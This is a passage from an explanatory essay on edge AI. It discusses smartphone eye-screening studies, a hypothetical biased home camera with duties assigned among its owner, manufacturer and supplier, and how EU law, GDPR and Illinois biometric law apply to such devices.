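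The benefits of local models can be just as concrete. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening With an Offline Artificial Intelligence System on a Smartphone* (2019), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues screened 213 people with diabetes in Mumbai for eye disease. The phone's model flagged all 15 patients who needed a referral and correctly cleared 175 of the other 198. Because there were only 15 such patients, the true detection rate could be as low as 78 per cent.

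In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a cloud system for the same disease in Thailand. Uploading a picture could take 60 to 90 seconds, and a two-hour internet failure at one clinic reduced the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. A local model would have avoided both problems, but it would not have helped with the 21 per cent of pictures that the system rejected for poor quality, many because of the lighting in the clinics.

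In these studies, the balance of benefit and harm depends on what the edge AI does. An eye-screening model has clear beneficiaries and few obvious criminal uses, while a tool that generates realistic pictures of identifiable people can harm someone who gains nothing from it. Suppliers should therefore decide separately whether to release each capability. They can release an eye-screening model for offline use without also releasing every image generator they develop.

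### Assigning duties after one failure

Suppose a care worker comes to look after the owner's mother, and the example camera describes him as "a suspicious man at the back door". The owner complains to the care worker's agency without looking at the picture, and the agency suspends the care worker for a week without pay. The stereotyped description is a representational harm, and the lost pay is an allocational one.

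The manufacturer's compressed language model labels dark-skinned men as suspicious more often than the supplier's original does. Before release, the manufacturer had tested only the average quality of the descriptions. It later discovered the bias and released a fix three weeks before the care worker's visit, but the owner had turned off automatic updates.

| Role | Person or company | Duty before the failure | Duty afterwards |
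|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner | Look at the picture before accusing anyone | Correct the complaint |
| Operator | The same owner | Install updates | Install the repair and keep the footage as evidence |
| AI service provider | Manufacturer | Test the compressed model for each group | Warn owners who have not installed the repair, and answer the care worker |
| Model supplier | Supplier | Report test results by group | Check whether other customers have the same problem |

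The manufacturer bears most of the responsibility for the description. It could have tested the model on thousands of pictures or prevented it from judging whether people look suspicious. An owner with a few visitors a week could hardly have noticed the bias. The owner is responsible for making an accusation without checking it, and the agency for suspending a worker without hearing his side.

This division follows the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that the cost of a harm should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. However, a manufacturer liable for every description might want to collect all of them, which would destroy the privacy that local processing offers. The manufacturer can meet much of its duty with tests before release and reports that people choose to send. People who do not own a camera should also be able to send reports,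 because otherwise the care worker could not complain.

### What the law covers

The EU AI Act has different names for these roles. A "provider" develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a "deployer" uses one professionally. "Operator" is the Act's general term for both and several others, so a contract that uses the term as Wingarz and colleagues do should define it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties.

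Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as identifying people by their faces at a distance, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. The amendment also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

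The shop's face-matching camera would probably be high-risk. The home camera that described the care worker probably would not, because describing visitors is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the agency used the camera to evaluate its staff, the rules on employment could apply.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so the care worker could not use it to recover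 his pay. The 10,000 cameras already sold remain under the older rules.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data. Private household activities are exempt, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Ryneš* (2014) that the exemption does not cover a home camera that also films a public street. The camera's owner needs a legal basis for recording passers-by and has to inform them, even if no picture leaves the device. A shop that matches faces would have to meet stricter conditions, because the law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people.

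A camera manufacturer cannot avoid the GDPR just by leaving the footage on the cameras. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. A manufacturer that decides to train its vision model on household pictures may therefore be responsible for that processing, even if it receives only model updates. The finished model may also count as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data is insignificant. Membership inference tests therefore provide legal evidence as well as serving as a security measure.

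The Biometric Information Privacy Act in the US state of Illinois requires companies to inform people and get their written consent before collecting face scans. People can sue for 1,000 dollars for a negligent violation or 5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed a claim about face and fingerprint recognition on iPhones because the data stayed on devices under the users' control and Apple had not collected them. Under EU law, a company may be responsible even for data that stays on users' devices if it decides the purpose of the processing.

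The Illinois act would still make the shop's plan almost impossible, because the camera has to scan a visitor's face before anyone can ask for written consent. Amazon left Illinois out when it launched face recognition for its Ring doorbells in December 2025.

### Values and rules in different regions

Wingarz and colleagues list ethical decision-making, data sovereignty and compliance as open challenges, partly because values and laws differ between regions. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured some of the differences in values. People from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. Most preferred to save the young over the old, but this preference was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers judging invented situations, so car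 makers should not treat their answers as instructions.

Following local opinion can also harm minorities. If most people in a town wanted alerts about a particular ethnic group, adapting the camera to local values would build discrimination into it. A more defensible framework would set minimum protections that owners cannot change and leave other choices to them. For example, alerts based on ethnicity could be blocked on every camera, while each household decides how long to keep footage within the legal limit.

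Compliance adds to the maintenance problem. With three legal configurations, the fleet's 72 possible combinations of hardware and software become 216, with an average of only 46 cameras each. The manufacturer can avoid some of this by applying the strictest rule everywhere, for example by leaving out face matching, but it then loses customers in places that allow the feature. A single configuration may also be impossible. If one country requires scanning on devices and another prohibits it, the manufacturer cannot sell the same camera in both and may have to leave one of the two markets.
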